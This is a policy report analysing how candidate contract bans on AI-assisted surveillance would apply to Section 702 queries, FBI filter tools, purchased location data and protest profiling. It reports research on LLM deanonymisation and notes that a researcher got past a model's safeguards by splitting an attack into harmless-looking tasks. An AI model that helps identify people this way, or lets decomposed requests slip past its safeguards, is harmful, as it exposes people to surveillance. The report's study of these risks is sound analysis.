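| Lawful-use standard | Permits if the search meets the FBI's rules | The FISA court does not require a warrant, but a request for "everything" may be too broad |
| Law-anchored ban | Cannot tell | Courts disagree about whether the search needs a warrant, and "surveillance" may not include searching |
| Listed-practices ban | Forbids, unless the contract makes an exception | The analyst is using the model to monitor and profile someone without consent |
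| Function-based ban | Permits | The request concerns one person in the country, not many |
| Authorisation-based ban | Forbids without a court order or an equivalent | No judge has approved work on the journalist |

The lawful-use standard gives the developer little to check. The model receives a name and a set of emails, which don't show whether the Deputy Director has approved the search. If the analyst skipped that step, the request would break the contract as well as the FBI's rules, but the developer would probably never find out.

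Under the law-anchored ban, the FBI can no longer argue that it was aiming at somebody else, because the analyst typed in the journalist's name. It would argue instead that searching isn't surveillance, and that the FISA court has approved its procedures. The developer could cite Judge Hall's ruling in response. Because the ban refers to the Fourth Amendment, whoever settles the dispute would have to answer the question Hasbajrami has raised in his appeal to the Second Circuit.

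The function-based ban was written to stop a model from assembling information about large numbers of people, so it would have stopped the search for 19,000 campaign donors. But it wouldn't stop a search for one journalist, senator or protest leader, and a government that wanted to intimidate its critics might need to search for only a few of them. An agency could also search for many people one at a time, because the ban permits each individual search.

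The authorisation-based ban matches Hall's view most closely. It is stricter than the 2023 board's proposal, which would have let the agent run the search and see whether it found anything before going to court. The ban's weak point is the word "equivalent", because the FBI could say that the Deputy Director's approval names the journalist and is therefore equivalent to a court order. A developer that wanted a judge to decide would have to say so in the ban.

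The authorisation-based ban would also hinder the FBI if the journalist were a victim. Suppose the contacts are hackers posing as officials, and the FBI wants to know what the journalist has sent them. The journalist would probably welcome the help, and under the listed-practices ban, their consent would be enough for the FBI to use the model. The authorisation-based ban has no exception for consent, so the FBI would need a court order or have to search without the model.

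## Does an AI model that sorts or summarises results run a query?

The FBI's special rules for US-person queries apply only if someone has run such a query. Suppose an FBI analyst searches for the cousin in Istanbul, gets 2,000 emails, and asks a language model to summarise what each correspondent wrote. The analyst never types the nurse's name, but the summary includes a paragraph about the nurse. If producing that paragraph involved a US-person query, the analyst needed a written reason and approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer. Otherwise, only the search for the cousin needed a justification.

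### The legal definition

Congress first defined "query" when it renewed Section 702 in 2018. A query is the use of one or more terms to retrieve unminimised Section 702 information, whether the text of a message or details such as who sent it. The Congressional Research Service compares querying to using an internet search engine.

The definition of a query depends on the words "term" and "retrieve". An analyst who searches for the cousin's emails, prints them and looks through them for the nurse's has probably run only one query, because the search for the cousin retrieved all of them.

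The extra protection for Americans also depends on the query term. Agencies must record each US-person query term they use. If an analyst reaches the nurse's emails without using such a term, the agency has no term to record, so auditors have no entry to check.

### The FBI's participants filter

The FBI ran into this problem with a much simpler tool than a language model. Since 2014, one of its main systems for storing FISA data had included a "participants filter". An analyst would run an ordinary search, such as one for the cousin's email address, then use a drop-down menu or search bar to choose someone in contact with the target. This brought up that person's messages. The menu also showed how many times each person appeared in the results.

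The FBI regarded the filter as a way of looking through results, so using it required no reason or approval, and the system didn't record each use. The law did not yet define a query when the FBI introduced the filter. The bureau's own policies on written reasons and sensitive searches came later still, in 2021 and 2022.

In August 2024, Justice Department reviewers questioned the filter while checking an FBI field office, and the FISA court ordered the government to report on it. The department concluded in February 2025 that choosing a participant was a query, and the FBI switched the filter off that month. The FBI then rebuilt the filter so that the system records each use as a query and shows the analyst the usual prompts. It switched the filter back on later in 2025, once the department was satisfied with the changes.

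The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the department's reasoning. When an analyst chose a participant, the system searched the raw data using that person's account as a query term, rather than just sorting what the first search had found. An analyst who chose the nurse's address was therefore using a term to retrieve the nurse's messages, which fits the definition of a query.

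PCLOB traces this conclusion to the way the FBI had configured the system. It also says that, in rare cases, the filter could produce messages that the first search had not, which suggests that the filter went back to the stored data instead of just hiding results on the screen. If it had only hidden results, the department might have decided that it wasn't a query, even though the analyst would have seen nearly the same messages. On this reasoning, whether a filter runs a query depends on how an engineer built the software, so an analyst could run a query without knowing it.

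### The searches nobody recorded

The system never recorded these searches, so nobody can now count them, and the Justice Department told the FISA court that it didn't have the historical data to check whether they followed the rules. The department thought most of them probably did, since each was narrower than a search that had already met the standard. PCLOB judged the privacy risk to be minimal for the same reason.

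That reasoning is only partly convincing. A search for the cousin may be justified because the cousin is likely to discuss foreign intelligence, but that is no reason to expect the nurse to discuss it. A narrower search can therefore be harder to justify than a broad one. The analyst could have opened the nurse's emails anyway, but might never have reached them among 2,000 results. The department accepted that analysts could have used the filter for improper searches about Americans, sensitive groups or ordinary crimes, though its investigation found no sign that anyone had.

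The Brennan Center is right that the FBI's reported number of US-person queries for 2024 is based on incomplete data, and that the true number is probably unknowable. It points out that the compliance rate has the same problem, because nobody audited these searches.

The center also accuses the FBI of evading the 2024 reforms, which is harder to show. The filter was ten years old when Congress passed the reforms, so the FBI can't have built it to evade them. But the FBI left it running for about six months after reviewers raised the problem.

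### The March 2026 ruling

On 17 March 2026 the FISA court approved the Section 702 procedures for another year but objected to similar tools at several agencies. The ruling is still classified, so any account of the court's reasoning rests on press reports.

Savage and Barnes (2026) gave the fullest account in the *New York Times*. They obtained unclassified talking points that the administration had sent to lawmakers. These confirm that the judge objected to "technical capabilities" that differ from agency to agency, but don't give the judge's reasons.

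One anonymous person familiar with the matter said the tools let analysts narrow the results of a search about a foreigner to the messages of specific people who had been in contact with that foreigner. According to the same person, the court held that using such a filter to look for an American's messages counts as a query for Americans' information. The agencies would have to redesign the tools to follow the rules for those queries, or apparently stop using them. The problem reportedly affected agencies across the intelligence community and a second FBI tool.

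Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) also cites a source who said the judge was concerned about filtering tools, but the outlet had not independently confirmed the *Times*'s account of the reasoning. According to the talking points, the White House had until 16 April to appeal or correct the problems. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) then reported, again citing one anonymous source, that the Justice Department was appealing. No outcome appears to be public.

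If the press accounts are right, the Brennan Center argues, the 2025 query figures for the FBI, NSA and CIA are incomplete too.

The court may also have gone further than the Justice Department did in 2025. The department looked at what the FBI's software did with a participant's account, whereas the court reportedly looked at what the analyst was trying to find. Under the court's approach, it might not matter whether the software went back to the stored data. But one person's paraphrase is weak evidence for a legal test. The judge may instead have examined each tool and found that it ran new searches, as the FBI's filter had. Goitein told The American Prospect that it was still unclear how analysts picked out specific Americans from the lists.

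The government has not published its arguments for the appeal. It could argue that "retrieve" means taking something out of storage, and that analysts have to narrow a long list of results to read it. If all narrowing counted as a query, an analyst might need a supervisor's approval to use the "find" command in an open document.

But if narrowing the results is never a query, analysts could avoid the rules on US-person queries by always starting with a foreigner. An analyst who knows which foreigner the nurse writes to could search for that foreigner, narrow the results to the nurse, and read the nurse's half of the correspondence without running a US-person query.

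### How the definition fits a language model

No public ruling applies this definition to language models. Patel notes that if the FISA court has considered how AI is used under Section 702, its analysis remains classified. The conclusions below are therefore this report's own inferences from the definition and the dispute over filters, and an agency's lawyers might reject any of them.

Agencies may already face this question. *Why bother querying FISA databases when you can prompt instead*, a post by the campaign group Restore the Fourth, cites reports that Anthropic told the Pentagon it was willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under FISA. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review note, infers from redacted documents that the CIA and NSA probably have tools resembling a search engine enhanced with a language model.

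**Searching by meaning.** A traditional search engine keeps an index of which documents contain each word. A newer one also turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way and returns the documents whose numbers are closest. Patel gives the example of asking who is organising a protest, which could bring up someone whose messages never use the word "protest".

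Asking an AI system a question is probably still a query, because the system uses the user's words to retrieve messages. It's harder to call it a US-person query. "Who is organising the protest?" doesn't identify anyone in advance, so the system would have no basis for requiring the approvals needed to search for an American. But "the nurse in Ohio with a cousin in Istanbul" should count as one, because the description is likely to identify a specific person even without a name.

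**Summarising by person.** Whether a summary counts as a query could depend on how the software produces it, which the analyst never sees and might not be able to tell from the finished summary. If the model can process all 2,000 emails at once, it can write a paragraph about each correspondent without retrieving anything further. If it can't, the software might fetch each correspondent's emails in turn, using their address as the search term. It would then be doing what the FBI's filter did, once for every correspondent.

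With the filter, the analyst had to select an American, the nurse, but a model that describes everyone gives the analyst the same information without that choice. Patel argues that a model can in effect get around limits on access to specific Americans' information by accessing all Americans' information.

**Ranking.** Ranking results usually retrieves nothing, so it probably isn't a query. But few people read all 2,000 results, so the order often determines which messages an analyst sees. An instruction to put the nurse's emails first uses a term that identifies the nurse and has much the same effect as the filter. An instruction to put "the most suspicious Americans" first could have that effect without naming anyone.

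**Running follow-up searches.** An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps with little supervision, might find the nurse's name in the cousin's emails and then search the whole store for it. This is the clearest US-person query of the group, because it retrieves messages with a term that identifies an American. The definition doesn't require a human to type the term.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considered a similar issue in a 2025 opinion on an NSA system that could automatically search Section 702 data for identifiers the agency had tasked under Executive Order 12333. The government accepted that these searches were queries and argued they met the required standard. It warned that suspending them would "significantly degrade" the NSA's ability to produce complete reports. The judge was not fully persuaded that the searches met the standard and asked for more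 information.

That standard is hard to apply to automated searches, because it depends on what the person conducting the query expected to find. If an AI agent runs 300 searches in a minute, the analyst who started it may not know what most of them were, let alone have had a reason for each.

However, follow-up searches may be the easiest of these operations to supervise, because each one goes through the database's own software, which can record the search term and hold the search until it is approved. A model that summarises emails it already has may leave no comparable record of whom it described.

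| What the model does | Does it use a term? | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for a name or address | Yes, one that identifies a person | US-person query, if the person is American |
| Searches by meaning | Yes, but it may not identify anyone | Query; a US-person query only if the description points to a specific American |
| Summarises results by person | Not unless the software fetches each person's messages separately | Unclear |
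| Ranks results | Not unless the user names or describes someone | Probably not a query |
| Runs follow-up searches | Yes | Query, and a US-person query whenever the term identifies an American |

A model can put the nurse's emails in front of an analyst by searching by meaning, summarising or ranking, without using a term that identifies the nurse. A contract that barred the model only from running "US-person queries" might not cover any of these.

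The FISA court's opinion also describes a side effect of automatic labelling. Some FBI alerts marked stored messages automatically, which "potentially involved queries". The deletion software could treat these messages as reviewed by a person and keep them longer than the rules allowed. One alert, meant to mark empty items, sometimes marked emails that had no text but still showed the sender. The FBI couldn't tell afterwards which marks had come from alerts. The court thought the intrusion was probably small because those items held little data, but a model that labelled every full email could cause the same problem on a much larger scale.

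Two proposals would make the technical details matter less. The first, from Goitein, is for Congress to redefine "query" to cover any search performed to find or access a US person's information, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". That definition would cover filters, and it would cover a summary if the analyst had asked about Americans. It might not cover a summary that described every correspondent by default, since the analyst wouldn't have been looking for an American.

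*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes "human observability" as the threshold test for automated steps in Section 702 surveillance. On one reading, the test is whether a person can see what the software produces. Building an index that nobody looks at would then raise fewer concerns than showing an analyst a paragraph about the nurse, however the software produced it. The drawback is that software can act on what it finds without showing anyone, as an automatic system for screening travellers might.

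### Who in the United States keeps appearing?

Suppose an NSA analyst searches Section 702 data for a foreign hacker, a lawful target, and gets 5,000 messages. The analyst then asks a model, "Who in the United States keeps appearing in these results, and what is each person doing?" The model lists 40 people and writes a paragraph about each.

The FBI's old menu could do part of this, since it showed how often each participant appeared. The Justice Department's finding concerned the next step, when an analyst chose a participant and retrieved that person's messages. That step is unnecessary with the model, because it can describe all 40 people in one answer. The request is therefore more intrusive than a single use of the filter, but harder to fit into the definition of a query.

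The analyst may have a good reason to ask, because Americans the hacker keeps writing to may be the next victims. According to a CIA fact sheet described by Nextgov/FCW, law enforcement used information from Section 702 to warn intended American victims of North Korean ransomware attacks. But if the target were a foreign politician, the same question could produce a list of American journalists and campaigners.

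| Candidate wording | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful-use standard | Cannot tell | It depends on whether the request counts as a US-person query |
| Law-anchored ban | Cannot tell | The request deliberately seeks people in the country, but analysing stored messages may not be "surveillance" |
| Listed-practices ban | Forbids, unless the contract makes an exception | The model is profiling people without their consent |
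| Function-based ban | Forbids | The model finds 40 people in the country and infers what each is doing |
| Authorisation-based ban | Forbids | No court order names the 40 people |

The lawful-use standard would ordinarily favour the agency, but here the result depends on whether the request counts as a US-person query, which is legally unsettled. If it does, the request probably breaks the rules, because the analyst has no specific reason to expect foreign intelligence from each of the 40 people. If it doesn't, the agency can say that the search for the hacker was the only query and was properly justified. The March 2026 ruling may settle the question, but the developer can't read it.

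The arguments under the law-anchored ban are much the same as in the journalist's case. The agency can't claim to target only foreigners, but it can still say that surveillance ended when it acquired the messages.

The function-based ban gives a clear answer for 40 people, but nobody knew there would be 40 until the model had gone through the messages. The same question about a different target might turn up only two Americans, which might not count as "many". The developer therefore couldn't apply this ban from the wording of the request alone.

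The authorisation-based ban has the opposite problem. The analyst is asking because the agency doesn't know who these people are, so it couldn't have obtained an order naming them beforehand. The ban would therefore stop the model from identifying the hacker's likely victims as well as a politician's critics. The analyst could still read the 5,000 messages and make the list by hand, which might take several days.

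## Does the ban cover data that is bought or public?

The government intercepted the nurse's emails, but it could learn a lot about the nurse without intercepting anything. If a weather app records the location of the nurse's phone, a data broker (a company that trades in personal information) may sell those records to a federal agency. Officials use the term "commercially available information" for data that anyone can buy.

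### How location records reach an agency

Resch, in *Surveillance for Sale*, describes two main routes that data takes from an app to a broker. In the first, the broker pays the app's developer to include code that sends the broker the phone's location, sometimes even when the app isn't open. The second is through the automatic auctions that decide which advert a person sees. The auction software sends many possible bidders details about the phone, often including its coordinates and its advertising ID, a number that identifies the device to advertisers. A company can keep those details even if it loses the auction.

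Several federal agencies buy personal data or tools for searching it. Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have bought phone location data from the brokers Venntel and Babel Street. The ACLU sued for records of these purchases and published spreadsheets with hundreds of thousands of location points that Customs and Border Protection had bought, a small fraction of what the agency could get. In 2022 the FBI signed a contract for thousands of licences for Babel Street's tool for searching social media and other open sources.

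An agency can also buy data about many people and look at only a few of them. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in January 2021 that it was funding another agency's purchases of phone location data from around the world. The DIA kept location points from inside the United States in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from lawyers, compliance staff and senior leaders. Staff had received approval five times in two and a half years.

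### Why buying can avoid a warrant

The legal argument for these purchases starts with two Supreme Court cases from the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* the Court held that people have no Fourth Amendment protection for their bank's records of their accounts, and in *Smith v. Maryland* it held the same for the phone numbers they dial. The Court reasoned in both cases that customers had voluntarily given the information to a company and so could no longer expect it to stay private. This reasoning is known as the third-party doctrine.

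The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. Investigators had made phone companies hand over 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, and the records placed the phone near four robberies. The Court held that obtaining the records was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for them. It reasoned that people carry their phones everywhere and that the phones produce these records automatically, so their owners haven't really chosen to share them. But the Court called its decision narrow and didn't discuss records that a company sells.

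The agencies have relied on that gap. Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* explains that the agencies read *Carpenter* as covering only cell tower records, and only when the government compels a company to disclose them. On that reading, an agency that buys the nurse's location history from a broker hasn't carried out a search.

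According to Resch, Laperruque compared this to police without a warrant paying a landlord $100 for a spare key to someone's home. The comparison is inexact because a landlord has no right to sell the police entry to a tenant's home, while a broker can often lawfully sell its records to an advertiser or a foreign company. Defenders of the purchases can reasonably ask why American agencies should be the only ones unable to buy data that their adversaries can get. Just Security replies that the intelligence agencies' own policy already accepts that government buyers need rules that private buyers don't. Unlike an advertiser, the government can arrest the nurse or put them on a watchlist after learning where they go on Sundays.

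### What *Chatrie* changed

The Supreme Court returned to location data on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had obtained a "geofence" warrant, which covers every phone in an area rather than a named suspect. The warrant required Google to produce location data for phones within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of the robbery. Google's records were more detailed than those in *Carpenter*, with a reading about every two minutes, accurate to around 20 metres.

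The government argued that such a short period of tracking wasn't a search, and that Okello Chatrie had given up any protection by letting Google store the data. The Court rejected both arguments and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Commentators disagree about how much the Chatrie ruling helps people whose data is for sale. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) argues that if people don't lose their rights by letting a phone service store their location, it makes little sense for them to lose those rights when the government pays for the data. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision "narrow and incremental" and describes it as a ruling about compelling a service provider to produce data. Because the police compelled Google, the agencies can still argue that buying data is different.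 Resch found no court that had directly decided the point.

The agencies' position is weaker than it was before *Chatrie*, because they can no longer rely on the third-party doctrine alone for phone location data. They have other arguments. ICE, for example, has claimed that location data raises no Fourth Amendment concern if it is tied to an advertising ID instead of a phone number. Laperruque and Ringrose call this claim spurious because a buyer can link the ID to a person. They don't expect a ruling soon, since people can't easily challenge purchases they don't know about. Chatrie's case took seven years to get this far.

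### The intelligence agencies' own rules

Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, asked a panel of advisers to study the intelligence agencies' use of commercially available data. The panel reported in January 2022, and ODNI's *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information* (2023) marked the report's public release that June. The panel found the data valuable for intelligence but much more sensitive than older kinds of public information, such as newspapers and phone books. It also found that the agencies didn't reliably know what they were buying. It advised them to catalogue their purchases and write stricter rules for sensitive data, but it didn't advise them to stop buying data.

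ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (May 2024) treats a purchase as sensitive if the data contains a "substantial volume" of identifying information about US persons. A much smaller amount is enough if it concerns matters such as health, religion or political opinions, or shows people exercising rights such as peaceful assembly. Before obtaining sensitive data, an agency must check its legal authority, weigh the data's value against the risks to privacy, and get approval from its head or a senior delegate, but it doesn't need a judge's approval. In an emergency, it can take these steps afterwards. ODNI replaced the framework with a formal policy memorandum later in 2024.

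Location records from a protest would almost certainly count as sensitive under this policy, but an official could still approve buying them. The policy forbids agencies to use bought data to act against someone "based solely on" that person's exercise of constitutional rights, so an agency might comply by giving a second reason. The policy also applies only to intelligence agencies, which leaves out ICE and Customs and Border Protection. Just Security objects that the policy doesn't identify any type of data that agencies may not buy, and that it lists safeguards only as examples.

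The policy may not last in its current form. ODNI's *Policies* web page still listed it in March 2026, but with a note that intelligence policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question faster than the courts. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 to 199 in April 2024. The bill would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying certain data about US persons, including their locations and information about their communications. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would cover more kinds of data. It has an exception for datasets when an agency can't remove Americans' data beforehand, but the agency would then have to follow strict minimisation rules.

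Neither bill has become law. Civil liberties groups urged Congress not to renew Section 702 unless it also restricted data purchases from brokers, but Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 before Congress had passed either measure. Sledge reported that by 20 November, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner were pushing to renew it before the new Congress arrived.

Many of the agencies that buy location data, such as ICE, don't collect under Section 702, so someone who supports both the programme and stricter rules on data brokers could object to risking the first to get the second. Advocates defend linking the two as a tactic, because the expiry of Section 702 forces Congress to negotiate about surveillance, while a separate bill on data brokers has no deadline.

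### How a model joins the records

A broker's records may show that a phone was at a protest, but not whose phone it was. They also show where the phone spends most nights. A voter file lists who is registered at that address and, in some states, their party. If three people live there, a public post complaining about sore feet after the march may show which of them went. An agency would learn little from any one of these records, but together they identify a protester and suggest that person's politics.

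Amodei gave this kind of assembly as a reason for Anthropic's ban. ODNI (2024) accepted that data which seems harmless alone "can in the aggregate raise significant privacy and civil liberty concerns". Ordinary software can match a phone to an address. A language model can also read thousands of untidy posts and judge whether their author is the person in another record, which used to take an investigator.

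In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues measured how well models can identify people from their online posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and had a model summarise each user's posts. They then removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers from the summaries and gave them to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

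If an agency got the same results for 10,000 protesters, it would have about 6,700 correct names and 740 wrong ones, for at most $40,000. The people wrongly named would be recorded in a file as having attended a protest where they may never have been.

The real success rate from posts alone would probably be lower. The users in the experiment had put their real names on their profiles, so they may not have been careful about what else they revealed, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. In a more controlled test, models matched Hacker News accounts to a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. At a setting where 99% of the matches were right, the models found 45.1% of the users, compared with 0.1% for an older method. But when the task was to link the same person's activity across different film forums on Reddit, the models found only 2.8%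 of users at that level of accuracy.

They also ran a more realistic test on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists and got two wrong, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. In an earlier attack on the same interviews, a researcher named Li got past a model's safeguards by splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless.

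An agency with location data would identify people more easily than these researchers did from text alone. Lermen and colleagues cite an older finding that four points in space and time are enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

### From "private information" to "commercially acquired"

OpenAI's first contract wording, in February 2026, restricted monitoring of US persons' "private information". The Pentagon's 2016 intelligence manual treats information as publicly available if any member of the public could buy it. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore have argued that records bought from a data broker weren't private, however much they revealed. Axios similarly reported that the wording would have left bought location, browsing and financial data "up for grabs".

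The March addition prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The word "identifiable" should cover records that carry an advertising ID instead of a name, so ICE's argument about those IDs would be harder to make under this contract.

The word "use" may matter even more. If only collecting data counted as surveillance under the contract, as the government argues, "or use" would add almost nothing, and courts usually avoid readings that make some of a contract's words pointless. OpenAI would therefore have a stronger argument against analyzing bought data than against analyzing intercepted emails, which the clause doesn't mention.

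Buying Americans' data still doesn't in itself violate the clause. An agency violates it only by deliberately tracking, surveilling or monitoring people, and the published text doesn't define any of those words. Laperruque asks whether working out where someone has been would count as "tracking" while giving that person a social score would not. EFF calls "deliberate" a red flag because agencies often rely on bought or incidentally collected data. That objection is strongest when an agency buys a worldwide dataset that happens to include Americans, and weaker once someone searches the dataset for the people who attended a particular protest in Chicago.

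### Public posts, shared records and contractors

The March clause also leaves some doubt about data that the Pentagon didn't buy itself.

| Source | Is it "commercially acquired"? |
|---|---|
| Public posts that staff copy for free | Probably not |
| The same posts, supplied by a paid monitoring service | Probably |
| Location data that another agency bought and passed on | Arguably, since the clause doesn't say who must have bought it |
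| Tax or benefit records from another agency | No |
| A contractor's data, when the agency sees only the results | Unclear |

The contract may still prohibit work marked "no" in the table. The word "including" makes bought data one example of what the clause covers, so deliberately monitoring Americans through their tax records could still break it. But the developer couldn't rely on its clearest piece of text and would have to argue about what "surveillance" means.

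Public posts are the hardest to write a rule for. Reading them is often harmless, and people who post under their own names usually want an audience. A protester might be happy for strangers to read one post about a march but not for an agency to combine ten years of posts into an account of their health, friends and politics. Because the posts are public in both cases, a developer can distinguish the two with a rule about what the model produces, but not with one about how the agency got the posts.

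An agency could avoid holding location data itself by paying a contractor to keep the data, analyse it and return only a list of names. ODNI's policy partly addresses this, since it applies when an intelligence agency gains "access" to sensitive data as well as when it collects a copy. A developer's contract could also cover data that anyone obtains or analyses on the agency's behalf. But if the contractor does the analysis with another company's model, the developer may see only the finished list.

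### A profile of everyone at a protest

Suppose a federal agency buys location records for the phones along the route of a protest march in Chicago. It uses a model to combine the records with public posts and voter files, and to write a profile of each of the 4,000 people it can identify. The agency doesn't suspect any of them of a crime.

| Candidate wording | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful-use standard | Cannot tell | No court has decided whether agencies may buy this data without a warrant, and other laws restrict files on protesters |
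| Law-anchored ban | Cannot tell | Buying data may not be "surveillance", and the Fourth Amendment question is open |
| Listed-practices ban | Forbids, unless the contract makes an exception | The model is tracking and profiling people without their consent |
| Function-based ban | Forbids | The model links records about thousands of identifiable people in the country |
| Authorisation-based ban | Forbids | No court order names the protesters |

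Under the lawful-use standard, the profiles may be the agency's biggest problem. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include one for authorised law enforcement. The profiles could therefore be illegal even if the agency bought the data legally. The agency's own lawyers would make that judgment first, and the developer might never hear about it.

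The law-anchored ban leaves out OpenAI's sentence about purchased data. With that sentence added, the ban would probably forbid the work. The agency couldn't easily call the monitoring incidental, because it chose these people for attending the march.

The listed-practices ban clearly applies to bought or public data because Anthropic's full policy covers surveillance of people's locations, online activities and associations, including through the analysis of existing data. An exception for foreign intelligence wouldn't obviously let the agency analyze such data, so it would have to negotiate another exception.

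The function-based ban is the best fit, because it applies whether the agency bought the records, copied them or already had them. The model could still estimate the size of the crowd, since that doesn't require identifying anyone. But the ban would also cover political campaigns, which routinely combine voter files with commercial data to decide whose doors to knock on. A developer that didn't want to lose those customers could limit the ban to government agencies and their contractors.

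The authorisation-based ban would block use of the model even if the agency got a warrant first. A geofence warrant like the one in *Chatrie* specifies a place and a time, not a person. If someone had shot a bystander during the march, police with a valid warrant for data on nearby phones couldn't use the model to work out who was there, unless the developer accepted the warrant as an "equivalent" of an order naming each person.

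## How many people, and which people, make surveillance mass and domestic?

Most people would probably call the profiling of 4,000 protesters mass surveillance, but the published texts from OpenAI and Anthropic give no number at which surveillance becomes "mass". "Domestic" is also unclear, because it could refer to the legal status of the people being watched, their location, or the agency watching them.

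### What the government means by "bulk"

The closest official term to "mass surveillance" is "bulk collection". President Obama defined it in Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28) in January 2014, and President Biden used nearly the same words in Executive Order 14086 in October 2022. Under Biden's order, the term means acquiring large quantities of signals intelligence "without the use of discriminants", such as specific identifiers or selection terms.

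Whether collection counts as bulk depends more on method than on size. An agency that records every call on a foreign phone link is collecting in bulk, but one that records only the calls of 300,000 listed phone numbers is not, even if it ends up with more calls. Machtiger (2021), in *Fixing PPD-28*, argues that the directive's distinction between bulk and targeted collection still allows massive data collection.

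"Bulk collection" would also be a poor term for a developer's contract. It covers only signals intelligence, so a ban on it would not apply to location records bought from a broker, and it would not restrict what a model does with data after collection. Such a ban would not have stopped the agency from profiling the protesters.

### Is Section 702 mass surveillance?

In both 2014 and 2023, the oversight board, PCLOB, agreed with ODNI that Section 702 is not a bulk programme, because the government chooses each target individually. The board explained in its 2014 report that the NSA can't, for instance, collect all the messages from a region just because it expects to find a target's among them. It contrasted this with the NSA's former phone records programme, which gathered records indiscriminately. But the board didn't think Section 702 resembled traditional wiretapping either, since judges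 don't approve individual targets, and it settled on the term "programmatic surveillance".

EFF argued the opposite in 2016, when the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under the programme. It cited a *Washington Post* study of intercepted conversations that Snowden had leaked, in which nine out of ten account holders were not the intended targets. The government then had about 89,000 targets, and the *Post* estimated that at that rate the programme would take in more than 900,000 accounts a year. If the same ratio held for the roughly 350,000 targets in 2025, the total would be about 3.5 million accounts. That is only a rough guide, because the leaked sample is old and many of the accounts would belong to foreigners.

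EFF also argued that the NSA searched the full contents of billions of messages on the internet's main cables to find those that mentioned a target. This argument is weaker now that such "abouts" collection has ended, though the NSA still has to pick targets' messages out of the passing traffic. PCLOB acknowledged in 2014 that this might require access to a larger body of messages, but said the government could use the others only to check quickly whether they contained a target's selector.

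Both descriptions can be accurate because they measure different things, but AI could make the board's description less reassuring. Choosing targets individually limits a programme partly because each choice takes an analyst's time. If a model could write a plausible justification for each of 5 million targets, a programme could collect on all of them and still not count as "bulk".

### Four tests for "mass"

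A developer could define "mass" in at least four ways. The thresholds in this table are only illustrations.

| Test | Surveillance is "mass" if | A case the test gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | It covers more than 1,000 people | An agency profiles all 300 members of a mosque |
| Share of a population | It covers more than 1% of the country | An agency tracks 3 million people, just under 1% |
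| No individual suspicion | The agency has no reason to suspect each person | The FBI traces the owners of 20,000 hacked computers to warn them |
| Persistence | It lasts more than a month | An agency identifies everyone at a one-day protest |

A test based on the number of people is the easiest to apply, but it can cover too much. Wittes points out that a ban on all large datasets about people might stop a model from studying vaccination patterns. He proposes limiting the ban to covert surveillance, which he presumes would exclude data the government gathers openly for purposes other than intelligence, law enforcement or defence. That limit would allow public health research, but it wouldn't protect the mosque.

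A threshold set as a share of the population would protect the mosque if "the population" meant its members, but then almost any group could count as a population. If police investigating a child's disappearance checked on all 40 residents of a hamlet, they would be surveilling 100% of its population, which would meet any such threshold.

The absence of individual suspicion is closest to what critics usually mean by "mass". EFF's *The 702 Ultimatum* (2026) describes mass surveillance as "lacking any of the individualized suspicion that our legal system is based on". Taitz, a lawyer at the ACLU, calls Section 702 "mass, warrantless surveillance" and objects that its targets can be almost any foreigner abroad. On this view, whether the mosque has 300 members or 3,000, the agency wrongs them by treating them all as suspects because of where they worship.

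But a developer usually can't see why an agency is interested in someone. An agency could also use a model to create the suspicion, by giving everyone in a city a risk score and then treating each high score as a reason to investigate that person.

How long surveillance lasts matters because a long record reveals more about someone's life than a short one. But the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that even brief tracking can count as a search.

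Combining these tests would work better than using any one alone. The ban could apply once an agency had used the model on more than a small number of people without a specific reason for each. The developer could count people across all of a project's requests, so the agency couldn't avoid the limit by working in batches. A limit of 50 would cover the mosque and the protest, and an exception for warning victims would deal with the hacked computers. The agency would still have to tell the developer its reasons, or at least keep a record of them that someone else could check.

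Wittes also considers the shortcut of letting Claude work on communications surveillance only if Congress has authorised the programme by statute. Claude could then help with Section 702 but not with collection under Executive Order 12333. He rejects the idea because so much surveillance doesn't involve communications. The rule wouldn't stop the government from building a giant database of DNA or medical records.

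### Whom does "domestic" protect?

| Basis for protection | Who is protected | Who drops out | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | US persons, anywhere in the world | Students, workers and tourists on visas; undocumented immigrants | Each person's immigration status |
| Location | Anyone in the United States | Americans abroad | Where each person is |
| Agency | Anyone a restricted agency might watch | Anyone watched by a different agency | Who the customer is |

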